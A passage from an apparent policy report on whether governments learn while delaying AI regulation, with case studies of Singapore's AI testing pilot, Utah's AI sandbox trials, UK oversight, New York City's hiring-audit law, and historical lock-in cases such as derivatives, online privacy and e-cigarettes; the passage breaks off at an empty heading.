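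AI Verify sets no pass mark. Suppose a company tests its hiring tool and finds that it shortlists 80 percent of qualified men and 60 percent of qualified women. The company decides what to do about the gap. It can run the software on its own computers and doesn't have to send the report to anyone, so the government learns about the gap only if the company chooses to disclose it. Uptake figures would add little, because a government could know how many companies had used the toolkit without knowing what any of them had found.

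The Global AI Assurance Pilot brought Singapore's government closer to the test results. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it owns, launched the pilot in February 2025. They matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives the rules: each application had to be in use or about to go into use, an outside firm had to test it, and the tests had to cover the whole application as well as the underlying model. The applications included an airport assistant, a bank's internal chatbot, an aid for money-laundering investigators and a tool that summarises medical reports.

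The organisers published the lessons and 17 case studies at the end of May. They found that the acceptable error rate depends heavily on the use, since a clinic can tolerate fewer mistakes than a customer service desk. The AI Verify Foundation notes that connecting a model to a company's own data and systems creates more places where something can fail, so a safe model does not guarantee a reliable product. Human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. IMDA then drafted a voluntary "starter kit" for testing against four risks: made-up facts, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the organisers said they also planned to build the findings into their testing software.

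This was a useful lesson about a remedy, and it took less than four months to learn. A legislature that had ordered every company to test its AI applications in 2024 might have assumed that software could do most of the testing. But 17 volunteers can't show how often AI applications fail, and an organisation whose chatbot behaved badly had little reason to sign up. The pilot was meant to develop testing norms, a market for outside testing and better tools, not to find out whether Singapore needed binding rules.

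In late 2024, Australia tested a draft tool for assessing the impact of AI projects at 21 government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) published the findings a year later so that it could revise the tool. The government had no trouble obtaining these results because its own agencies were the users.

### How Utah trades legal relief for evidence

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government suspends or relaxes a rule for one company, for a limited time and on agreed conditions. Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024 to run such trials as part of a "learning laboratory". The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024) lists researching AI's risks and benefits and evaluating current or proposed regulation among the programme's legal purposes.

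The Utah Office of AI Policy cannot grant regulatory relief alone, because the agency that regulates the activity must also sign. A trial lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by up to 12 months each time. The company must report on measures fixed in its agreement, and the law requires the state to audit it. In the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials say they make these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule should change and what the new version should contain.

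Utah is a good candidate for a case where deliberate regulatory waiting produced learning. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Work* states, "We cannot regulate what we do not yet understand." Utah combined waiting with some regulation, though. The law that created the office also required people in regulated occupations to disclose some uses of AI and confirmed that consumer protection law still applied.

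### From a chatbot trial to a chatbot law

The Utah Office of AI Policy chose mental health chatbots as its first topic. Utah residents were already using them, but no rule required a chatbot to disclose that it wasn't a person or limited what its maker could do with the personal information users shared. Officials surveyed licensed professionals, toured the state to hear from the public, and held panels and focus groups. About 5 percent of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, according to the office's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024).

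On December 2, 2024, the office signed its first agreement with a company, ElizaChat, whose app offers emotional support to teenagers through their schools. Under Utah law, only licensed people may practise mental health therapy. If the app accidentally provided therapy, ElizaChat would have 30 days to correct the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. In return, the company had to refer severe cases to a trusted adult and send the state regular reports on performance, safety and outcomes.

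Utah's law on mental health chatbots, H.B. 452, took effect the following May. The trial is unlikely to have been the source of the law, because the year-end report that announced the agreement already contained the main proposals for legislation, including limits on selling users' data and legal protection for developers who followed safety practices. Zach Boyd, director of the Utah Office of AI Policy, later found the data from ElizaChat educational, according to Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*. The office's own account, *ElizaChat*, describes the terms of the trial but gives no results.

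Utah seems to have learned mostly by asking people. Therapists and users had seen the chatbots at work and had no product to protect, so the state didn't need legal power to make them talk. It also sought out people who don't normally take part in lawmaking, such as residents of care facilities and the parents of children with mental illness. Clinicians tended to stress the dangers, while people who had lived with mental illness often stressed that the chatbots were available and helped them, according to the SCI Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*. If the state had heard only from professional bodies, it might have come closer to a ban.

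The survey result is more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of how common harm is. If each therapist has 50 clients, and each therapist in the 5 percent knows of one client whom AI harmed, that would be one client in 1,000, but nobody knows how many of the 1,000 had used a chatbot. The survey also missed people who use a chatbot because they can't get a therapist, and clinicians may notice a competitor's harms more readily than its benefits.

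The law fits this kind of evidence fairly well because it deals with problems that officials could establish without knowing the injury rate. Companies may not sell identifiable health information or use what someone tells a chatbot to choose advertisements. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first conversation, after any gap of seven days, and whenever a user asks. Fines reach $2,500 per violation.

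To encourage companies to address the harder question of clinical safety, the state gives them a defence against accusations of practising therapy without a licence if they file a detailed safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must explain how the company tests the chatbot, assesses risk and involves licensed therapists. It must aim to make the chatbot no riskier than a session with a human therapist, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025).

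*Governing AI for Mental Health* objects that this makes the clinical safety measures effectively voluntary, and that the law doesn't define meaningful involvement by therapists, so a developer could meet the requirement with very little professional advice. The filed policies have the same weakness as frontier safety frameworks, since they describe what a company intends to do. The public can't automatically see them, and the bill provided no new money, according to the Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)*.

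Even so, all four steps of learning took place within about a year: the risk was visible, therapists detected it, officials asked them about it, and legislators acted. Few other cases of regulatory waiting come as close to what its supporters promise.

### A harder test with prescriptions

Utah's trial of automatic prescription refills gave the state a count of both successes and failures, which the chatbot survey couldn't provide. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew about 190 medicines for $4 through an AI service called Doctronic. The company's physicians are meant to check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician.

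The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data Doctronic had given the state. Between January and September the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic had publicly claimed 97 percent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. The state was only then checking the company's figures, with help from ten volunteer clinicians.

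Even if the company is right that nobody came to harm, 600 refills is a small number. A system that harmed one patient in 200 would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 600 refills without harming anyone:

(1 − 1/200)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The trial therefore can't rule out a rate of harm that would be alarming if the service spread to millions of people. Doctronic also might not hear about every injury, because a patient who reacts badly to a medicine weeks later may go to a different doctor.

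One form of regulatory relief may have made learning harder. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine reported that Utah had excused Doctronic from the duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request. An investigator trying to trace an injury to a refill would want that record. The researchers also found that the company's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration, which would limit what anyone could learn from lawsuits. The office says that patients keep all their legal remedies and that its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability.

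The state also left out people who could have helped. The head of Utah's medical licensing board said its members learned of the trial from the news. In March, 11 of them asked the state to stop the trial, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). None of the five people then overseeing the programme was a doctor.

Officials did adjust the trial. The original agreement let Doctronic move to lighter supervision after 250 refills in total, so experience with one common medicine could have led to lighter supervision for all the others. The office now counts refills separately for each group of medicines. It has also removed two drugs from the list and meets regularly with a working group from the medical board.

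Newer trials have stricter terms. In one, an AI system may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, but at first two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Any serious injury must be reported to the state within 24 hours and would return the system to full human review. These terms could reflect lessons from Doctronic, or just the greater danger of starting a new treatment. The state approved three more health trials in early October, before it had finished checking Doctronic's results. According to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026), these three trials could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

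On November 24 the office published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Systems that act before a clinician reviews their decisions would be allowed only in the sandbox, and no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), checking only a sample of decisions, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Utah's trials use both methods in their later stages. The trial preceded a substantive draft rule by less than a year, but the draft alone doesn't show whether Doctronic's data or the doctors' protests influenced it more.

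### The UK's principles and its monitoring promises

Unlike Utah, which made agreements with companies, the UK relied on advice to regulators. In 2023 the government gave regulators five principles to apply, and in February 2024 it promised a system for checking whether this worked. A new team in the technology department would continuously examine AI risks across the economy and judge whether the responses were effective. It would keep a register of risks, partly to spot any that fell into gaps between regulators' remits. A monitoring and evaluation plan would set out measures and data sources, and officials would review whether regulators had the powers they needed. The government also asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024 and offered them £10 million to build their skills.

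On paper, this was a more complete learning system than Utah's, since it covered the whole economy and included a check on the policy itself. Two years later, three of the regulators gave evidence to MPs and peers, which is recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told them that some AI chatbots and image generators were not clearly covered by online safety law. The register and the review of powers were supposed to reveal gaps like this, but, as the AI minister acknowledged, it emerged mainly through conversations in Parliament.

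A register can list only the problems somebody finds, and regulators varied widely in their ability to find them. Ofcom had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) had a budget of £17.1 million, the same as in 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described this as a 35 percent cut and said the commission would do much more on AI if it could afford to. The EHRC enforces equality law, so the biased hiring tool in the government's 2024 example would be its concern.

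The promised £10 million could not have closed such a gap. The government had written to 13 regulators about their AI plans, and splitting the money equally would have given each about £770,000.

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that the regulators told the committee that equality law and other existing rules mostly cover AI discrimination, and that a lack of money was the main obstacle. Supporters of restraint can fairly cite this as evidence that existing law already covers much of the problem. But underfunded regulators mostly react to complaints, and hidden discrimination rarely leads to any.

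None of the three can refuse to let an AI product onto the market. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has the strongest tools for gathering evidence. Organisations must consult it about some high-risk uses of personal data, and Parliament has given it new powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Those powers come from a statute that, unlike the five principles, binds companies.

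Stephenson also described a failure inside government. The tax authority used AI to look for parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63 percent of the cases the parents had not permanently left. Some had flown out and come home over the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, so the data didn't show their return. Officials could have discovered this without any company's cooperation by checking a sample of cases by hand before relying on the results. In a slower example, police began using live facial recognition in 2016, and the government was only starting to consider specific rules ten years later.

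### New York City's audit law

A legal duty to produce evidence can also fail. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely on automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. This is close to the evidence-gathering rule that would have helped Ms Smith, the rejected applicant in the UK government's example.

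For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if software replaces human judgement in a hiring decision or substantially assists it. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does that. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool didn't count, or might be ignoring the law, and nobody can tell which from its website. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance".

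The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 12 percent of women and 15 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published ratios were above that level. Perhaps most hiring tools are fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to it.

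Supporters of restraint can reasonably cite this case as evidence that a disclosure law does not guarantee disclosure. It is weaker evidence for leaving disclosure to employers, since without the law the students might have found no audits at all.

### Design features that mattered

Whether a scheme was compulsory mattered less than whether companies could choose which results the government saw. Utah's voluntary survey went to therapists, who had little to hide, while New York employers could in practice exempt themselves from the city's compulsory audits. The city could cheaply reduce this problem by requiring every large employer that considers itself exempt to file a short statement explaining why. Officials could then check a random sample, and an employer that reported nothing would clearly be in violation. The US car safety regulator got something similar from monthly confirmations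 until it dropped them in 2025.

Deciding in advance what to count also helped. Utah's refill agreement covered completed requests as well as problems, so outsiders could see how little experience Doctronic's claims were based on. Singapore's pilot produced detailed case studies but no failure rate, which was reasonable for a project about testing methods. The UK launched its policy with a promise to choose its metrics later, which makes it harder to compare conditions before and after the launch.

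Someone with time and expertise then has to read the results. Singapore paired each participant with a specialist firm, while Utah relied on volunteers to check an automated medical service. The EHRC was trying to oversee AI with a budget set before most of these products existed.

Utah's office must report its findings and any laws it recommends to a legislative committee before November 30 each year, according to the Utah Legislature. Each trial ends unless the office decides to extend it. The UK set no comparable date for deciding whether its principles had worked.

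Utah's deadlines don't guarantee that the evidence will be ready in time. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, when journalists published figures that the state was still checking. The service was still operating under a sandbox agreement at the start of December. Utah could avoid this by requiring an independent check of a company's results before any extension.

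## When delay led to lock-in

Utah can end its prescription trial by letting an agreement expire, and few patients would notice. Governments have found it much harder to regulate industries that had grown for years under light rules. This lock-in has several causes, which often operate together.

### How waiting removes choices

Suppose a government waits five years before deciding whether to regulate hiring software like the biased tool in the UK government's example. In that time, large employers dismiss the recruiters who used to read applications and rebuild their personnel systems around the software. They can't recover what they spent on the change, so a rule that would have cost them little in the first year now makes them pay to rebuild again. Small firms that never had recruiters come to depend on the tool, and they will object to losing it even if they dislike the company that makes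 it.

The vendors change too. After five years they have revenue, a trade association and lobbyists. Each would gain a lot from blocking a rule, while each rejected applicant has less at stake and may not know that software was involved. The vendors will therefore usually be better organised, even if the applicants lose more in total.

A legislature can also create lock-in directly by temporarily banning new rules. The companies that benefit from the ban will lobby to extend it. Congress has several times extended its ban on passenger safety rules for spaceflight.

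A government with enough money and political will can overcome all of these obstacles, but it can't recall an AI model once the developer has posted its weights, because anyone can copy them. A later law could stop the developer from offering the file, but it could not reliably remove copies from private computers around the world.

### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of corn. A company with a variable-rate loan might protect itself from rising interest rates with a derivative called a swap, in which it pays a bank a fixed rate and receives a variable one. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, while others are contracts that two parties negotiate privately in the over-the-counter market.

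The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures exchanges, exempted a broad group of swaps from most of its rules in January 1993. It studied the market that year and saw no need for fundamental changes, but it kept the power to revisit the exemption. In 1994 a working group of the country's main financial regulators told Congress that this power "can always be drawn upon", according to *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998).

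Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999, tried to draw on it. The market had grown quickly, and congressional auditors had counted 360 substantial losses among its customers. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a request for public comment from that May, the CFTC asked whether the exemption still suited the market and, for example, whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report to the commission. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind". It was open to loosening the rules as well as tightening them, and promised that any new restriction would apply only to the future.

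This was a very mild step for a regulator, but the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission all objected. Their main worry was legal uncertainty, according to *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Futures contracts generally had to trade on an exchange to be legal. If the CFTC implied that some swaps were really futures, a party losing money on a swap might ask a court to cancel it. The market had grown so large under the exemption that even questioning it looked dangerous.

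There was little evidence that the question did any damage. Born testified in July that her staff had seen no adverse effects, and that officials from the agencies opposing her could not cite any disruption when Congress asked. However, one participant in a February 1999 discussion told the GAO and others present that clients had inundated his firm with calls about whether their contracts were enforceable.

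Dealers and customers both wrote to the CFTC. SIA (1998), the securities industry's trade association, disputed the commission's authority over swaps and argued that Congress had reserved the question for itself. The Investment Company Institute's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), written on behalf of investment funds that used these contracts heavily, was milder and urged very careful consideration before any change.

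Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve and a leading opponent of new rules, admitted on the day the CFTC issued its request that nobody would fully know how vulnerable the market was "until we have it really tested". He expected that test to come eventually, which meant that government would learn the answer from a crisis.

A partial test came in September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted. The fund held derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital, according to Born (2011) in *Deregulation*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by 14 of the fund's trading partners. The fund had sent its audited accounts to the CFTC in March, and the commission later told the GAO that nothing in them had raised concern. A reporting duty therefore existed, but it did not cover the information that mattered.

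A few weeks after the rescue, Congress barred the CFTC from proposing or issuing new rules on swaps before March 31, 1999. The bar lasted less than six months and was nominally a learning period, since two committee chairmen had asked the regulators' working group to study the market in the meantime.

The working group reported in November 1999, after Born had left office. According to Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, it recommended excluding many over-the-counter derivatives from the CFTC's governing law, mainly to end the legal uncertainty. *From bombs to boons*, a study of the decade before the law, argues that changes in officials' ideas about derivatives and financial risk made this possible. In December 2000 Congress removed the market from the CFTC's jurisdiction and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to it. This was deregulation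 rather than continued waiting, and the power that regulators had described as always available was gone after six years.

| Date | Face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide |
|---|---|
| June 1998 | $69.9 trillion |
| June 1999 | $81.4 trillion |
| June 2008 | $672.6 trillion |

The market grew by 16 percent in the year to June 1999. After the 2000 law, it grew more than sevenfold in seven and a half years, or about 30 percent a year. These figures are face value, which greatly overstates the money at risk. The law can't account for all of this growth, because a worldwide credit boom was also under way. But the longer the exemption lasted, the more contracts a new rule would have disturbed.

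In 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on $79 billion of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default. AIG had set aside no reserves for them. The government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. Lock-in lasted almost ten years, until the financial crisis led Congress to bring most of the market under regulation in 2010.

Experts still disagree about how much the 2000 law contributed to that crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called the law "a key turning point", and Stout (2011), in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, blamed it above everything else. Four of the commission's ten members dissented. Three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), jointly pointed out in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that large financial firms also failed across Europe,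 often under stricter regulation, and that derivatives unrelated to credit played no meaningful part.

The European failures are good evidence against blaming one American law for the whole crisis, but they don't show that the exemption was harmless. Even the dissenters attributed AIG's failure partly to ineffective regulation. Born is not a neutral witness, since she lost the argument in 1998 and later sat on the inquiry. But the case for lock-in depends on whether the regulator could still act when it wanted to, not on what caused the crisis. By 1998 it could not even ask for information without provoking Congress to stop it.

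### Online privacy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, held its first workshop on online privacy in 1995. It chose to rely on voluntary action by companies while it learned about the market. To measure the results, 40 staff members spent two weeks in March 1998 checking what personal information more than 1,400 websites collected and what they told visitors about it.

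The FTC judged sites against four principles: telling people what data they collect (notice), letting them limit its use (choice), letting them see and correct it (access), and protecting it (security). Mary Culnan, a Georgetown University professor, ran a similar survey in 1999, and the FTC repeated its own in 2000.

| Survey | Sites with any privacy disclosure | Sites at least touching on all four principles |
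|---|---|---|
| 1998, sample of all US commercial sites | 14% | Not reported |
| 1998, most popular sites | 71% | Not reported |
| 1999, sample of heavily visited sites | Higher than in 1998 | 10% |
| 2000, sample of busy sites | 88% | 20% |
| 2000, most popular sites | 100% | 42% |

The rise from 14 to 88 percent exaggerates what voluntary action achieved, because the 2000 sample came from a list of the busiest sites and the 1998 sample did not. A fairer comparison is between the most popular sites in each year, where the rise was from 71 to 100 percent. Companies had learned to post a privacy notice, but most still did not offer all the protections that the notice was supposed to describe.

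The first survey led to a law for only one group, children. Of the 212 children's sites surveyed, 89 percent collected personal information from children and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. The FTC asked Congress to legislate and, according to what the agency later told legislators, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months after that request.

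For adults, the FTC decided in 1999 to give companies more time. In May 2000 it concluded that voluntary efforts were not enough and recommended a general law, based on the four principles, for commercial websites that collect personal information. The FTC told a Senate committee in *Privacy Online* (2000) that only 8 percent of the sampled sites displayed a seal from one of the industry's main enforcement programmes.

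The FTC approved the report by three votes to two. Swindle (2000), in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and an unwarranted reversal. The other dissenter, Thomas Leary, opposed only part of it. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he still favoured legislation to improve disclosure, because inconsistent privacy notices could leave consumers more confused.

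This was an unusually good learning process. The government collected the evidence itself, so it didn't have to trust companies' reports. It repeated the measurement and changed its mind when voluntary action fell short. But Congress passed no general privacy law for the next 26 years. In September 2026, experts still thought a federal law was highly unlikely that year (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*).

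A national privacy law is harder to pass now partly because states have passed their own. Twenty-two states have privacy laws, and a Republican bill would override them with one national standard. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the House dispute that June. Supporters said that the state laws confuse businesses and leave Americans in other states unprotected. Democrats objected that residents of Maryland and California would lose stronger protections. In 2000 Congress could have passed a national law without taking much away from any member's constituents. Now it has to satisfy defenders of the state laws as well as the companies that use the data.

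Delay may not be the main cause of the stalemate, since Congress might have rejected a general law in 2000 for other reasons. But Congress had quickly passed the children's law two years earlier, so it was able to act on the FTC's evidence.

The FTC also wrongly predicted that without privacy protections, electronic commerce "will not reach its full potential". Online shopping became enormous without a general federal privacy law. It might have grown even more with one, but consumers' distrust did not obviously hold the industry back, so legislators who doubted the commission's economic argument in 2000 had some reason to.

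### E-cigarettes

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes in 2016. Companies already selling them initially had until 2018 to apply for authorisation and show that their products were appropriate for public health. In July 2017 the FDA postponed the deadline to August 2022. It wanted time to develop product standards and guidance, and hoped that less harmful products would help adult smokers give up cigarettes. Companies could keep selling in the meantime.

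The harm appeared in two national surveys within a year. In Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey of school pupils, the share of final-year high school students who had recently vaped nicotine rose from 11 percent in 2017 to 21 percent in 2018. That was the largest one-year increase for any substance in the survey's history. The government's National Youth Tobacco Survey showed almost the same rise among all high school students, whose vaping rate reached 27.5 percent in 2019.

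Neither survey depended on company reports. Researchers asked the same questions every year, so they had a baseline from before the postponement. If the FDA had relied on manufacturers, it would have learned how many devices they sold but probably not how many of the buyers were 16.

The FDA's head called teenage vaping an epidemic in September 2018. The agency put pressure on manufacturers and proposed bringing the deadline for many flavoured products forward by a year, to 2021. Health groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics had already sued over the postponement. In May 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the FDA had no authority to let companies skip the review for so long, and in July he gave the companies ten months to apply. The pandemic delayed the deadline to September 2020.

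By then the market had grown so much that companies applied to sell more than six million products, counting every flavour and strength. The FDA could not review them all promptly, and many unauthorised products stayed on sale. Youth vaping still fell, to 7.8 percent of high school students by 2024, after tighter enforcement, a higher legal age for buying tobacco and the disruption of the pandemic. The delay made regulation slower and more expensive, but not impossible. However, a later rule could not undo the harm to teenagers who became addicted during the wait.

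### Not learning and not acting

The government lacked important facts about the derivatives market. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still seeking information about the exposures from Lehman's derivatives. Regular reports on who owed what to whom would have helped, and Born had raised the subject of reporting ten years earlier.

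With online privacy, the government had the facts, but Congress did not act on them. More surveys would probably have changed little. The Federal Reserve also failed to act on what it had been told about risky mortgages. According to Born, the Fed had legal power to regulate lending nationwide, and lenders, consumer advocates and its own staff had all told it that standards were falling. Those warnings identified a problem, but the Fed's general counsel later explained that "the mind-set was there should be no regulation" unless someone had already identified one.

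Evidence-gathering rules can only fix a lack of information. A government that lacks facts about AI can require companies to disclose them. If officials already have the facts but don't want to act, or if companies can persuade legislators to stop them, further disclosure may only produce more warnings. The financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, which probably had some effect on how legislators read the evidence.

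E-cigarettes fall somewhere in between. The FDA learned of the problem quickly and responded, but a judge restored the firm deadline. The health groups could win because a statute already required the review, whereas no court could have enforced a privacy law that Congress had never passed.

These cases are well known partly because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often waiting leads to lock-in. An estimate would require a list of all the times governments deliberately waited, including those where the feared harm never appeared and nobody wrote a history. Governments also sometimes act after waiting. The EPA eventually required companies to report on nanoscale materials, the US car safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes, and Congress protected children's data.

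### A permanent bar that supporters call a success

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 temporarily barred states and cities from taxing internet access or placing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. R Street, a think tank, cites it as a moratorium that worked. By contrast, R Street complains that the communications regulator mostly ignored provisions of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 directing it to hold back from regulating.

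If the tax bar was good policy, its permanence was an advantage, because companies could plan around it. A wait that becomes a lasting rule is harmful only if the rule is wrong or conditions change. But the tax bar is an unconvincing example of learning. Supporters had wanted to protect a young industry, and by 2016 that industry contained some of the largest companies in the world. Congress had 18 years to find out what the bar cost states and whether online businesses still needed it, but it probably made the bar permanent because ending it had become unpopular, since people would have seen a new tax on their internet bills.

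R Street also argues more broadly that the Clinton administration and Congress helped the internet flourish in the 1990s by letting people launch new services without first getting official permission. This is plausible, because a licensing scheme for websites in 1996 would have burdened thousands of small firms, and officials could not have known which services people would want.

It is hard to know how much regulatory restraint contributed to the success of the American internet, because nobody can rerun the decade with stricter rules, and the United States also had large capital markets, leading universities and a single language. Restraint also involved several separate choices. Congress could have passed the privacy law the FTC proposed in 2000 without requiring websites to get licenses. American companies have grown under the children's privacy act since it took effect that year. The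 success of the internet is good evidence against requiring permission for every new service, but weaker evidence against a basic rule on personal data.

### Whether early laws lock in too

Supporters of restraint, such as Dickinson and Frazier, argue that rules also create lock-in. If rules did so as easily as waiting does, the risk of lock-in would give a government no reason to prefer acting early. Europe and Colorado have both tried to change early AI laws, so their experience is a partial test of this argument.

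The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply in August 2026, with another year for AI embedded in regulated products. The EU took less than a year to agree to postpone the two deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The act already had organised defenders. Civil society groups had lobbied hard for it and feared losing what they had won, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write in The Regulatory Review. Observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the revision. The groups could not prevent the delay, but the high-risk duties remain in the law and companies still have to prepare for them. An early law can therefore be hard to abandon even when legislators can easily postpone it.

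Colorado, by contrast, had abandoned its AI law by July 2026. Governor Jared Polis had warned when he signed it that such rules could create "a complex compliance regime", according to R Street. The reversal took about two years and happened without a disaster, whereas reversing the federal exemption for derivatives took almost ten years and a financial crisis.

This may be partly because the two policies benefited different groups. The derivatives exemption benefited a small number of wealthy dealers who knew exactly what they would lose without it. Colorado's law would have protected job applicants, tenants and borrowers, most of whom had probably never heard of it, while the companies facing its costs had good reason to oppose it. If this pattern is general, early rules on AI will tend to be easier to undo than early exemptions.

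Two cases can't establish that, and neither law's main duties were in force long enough to produce lock-in. The European high-risk rules have not taken effect. Once companies have hired auditors and compliance staff, those people may defend the rules. The largest developers may also come to favor requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. California's old flammability standard for furniture stayed in place long enough to spread harmful chemicals across the country.

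The revisions did not show that legislators were learning, either. Europe had no experience of enforcing its high-risk duties when it postponed them, and Colorado had next to none when it repealed its law. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want revision to follow evidence, but in both places the politics and the practical difficulties changed before much evidence was available. A legislature can fail to learn whether it acts early or waits.

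### What is visible in AI now

Published weights are the clearest example of lock-in in AI today. Developers have already released capable models that anyone can download, and no government can withdraw them. Open models can match the hacking ability of closed ones within months, so if a government spends a year studying whether a closed model's hacking skills are dangerous, people may be able to download a similar model before the study ends. Most uses of open models are harmless, and defenders can use them too. But if a particular ability is too dangerous to spread, a government has to find that out before developers publish the weights of a model that has it.

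Organised groups that benefit from delay are visible in AI too. The clearest sign is litigation, such as xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images. But the industry is not united, since OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a legal duty to report certain incidents. In 1998, by contrast, the securities industry's trade association disputed the CFTC's authority over swaps.

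A federal bar on state AI laws is still a proposal. If Congress adopts the three-year version now in draft, the precedents of spaceflight and internet taxes give good reason to expect requests for an extension, especially if the companies involved have grown richer by then.

The idea that investment in AI and people's dependence on it will prevent regulation is still conjecture. Companies have spent huge sums on data centres and many people use AI every day, but legislatures have so far still acted. California and New York have passed reporting laws, and Australia moved from voluntary guidance to planning a law in about seven months.

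Those measures mostly require companies to test, monitor and report, so users hardly notice them. Dependence would matter far more if a government wanted to withdraw a model that hospitals or banks had built into their daily work. Regulators could find out now how hard that would be by asking large users how long they would need to replace a model and what would stop working in the meantime.

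## What evidence would justify ending restraint

An exit condition is a test, fixed in advance, for when restraint ends. Asking hospitals how long they would need to replace an AI model is useful only if a government has decided which answer would make it act. Neither Thierer's moratorium proposal nor Australia's 2025 plan had an exit condition. The UK government published a set of conditions in February 2024, but they did little to guide its later decisions.

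### Britain's five conditions

The UK government wrote that it would consider binding rules for developers of the most capable models if five things were true at once:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate.
- It had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
- It was not sufficiently confident that "all relevant parties" would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
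- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively.
- It was confident that rules would significantly reduce risk "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

Ministers already had evidence for some of these when they published the list. They accepted that the developers of such models had the least clear legal responsibilities, and that a company using someone else's model might be badly placed to find or fix the model's flaws. They also outlined possible duties for the few developers whose models crossed a threshold based on computing power and tested abilities. But they left open which duties to impose and when to intervene, and promised a series of expert discussion papers on such questions.

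The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded the same week. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson supported the general approach but called the conditions "extremely broadly defined", which left the government with no clear target. Whittlestone was then advising the technology department one day a week. They asked how ministers would decide whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments, and when ministers would recheck the conditions. They also wanted compulsory reporting and a legal right for the AI Safety Institute to see models, without waiting for a full AI bill.

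### How policy changed without the conditions

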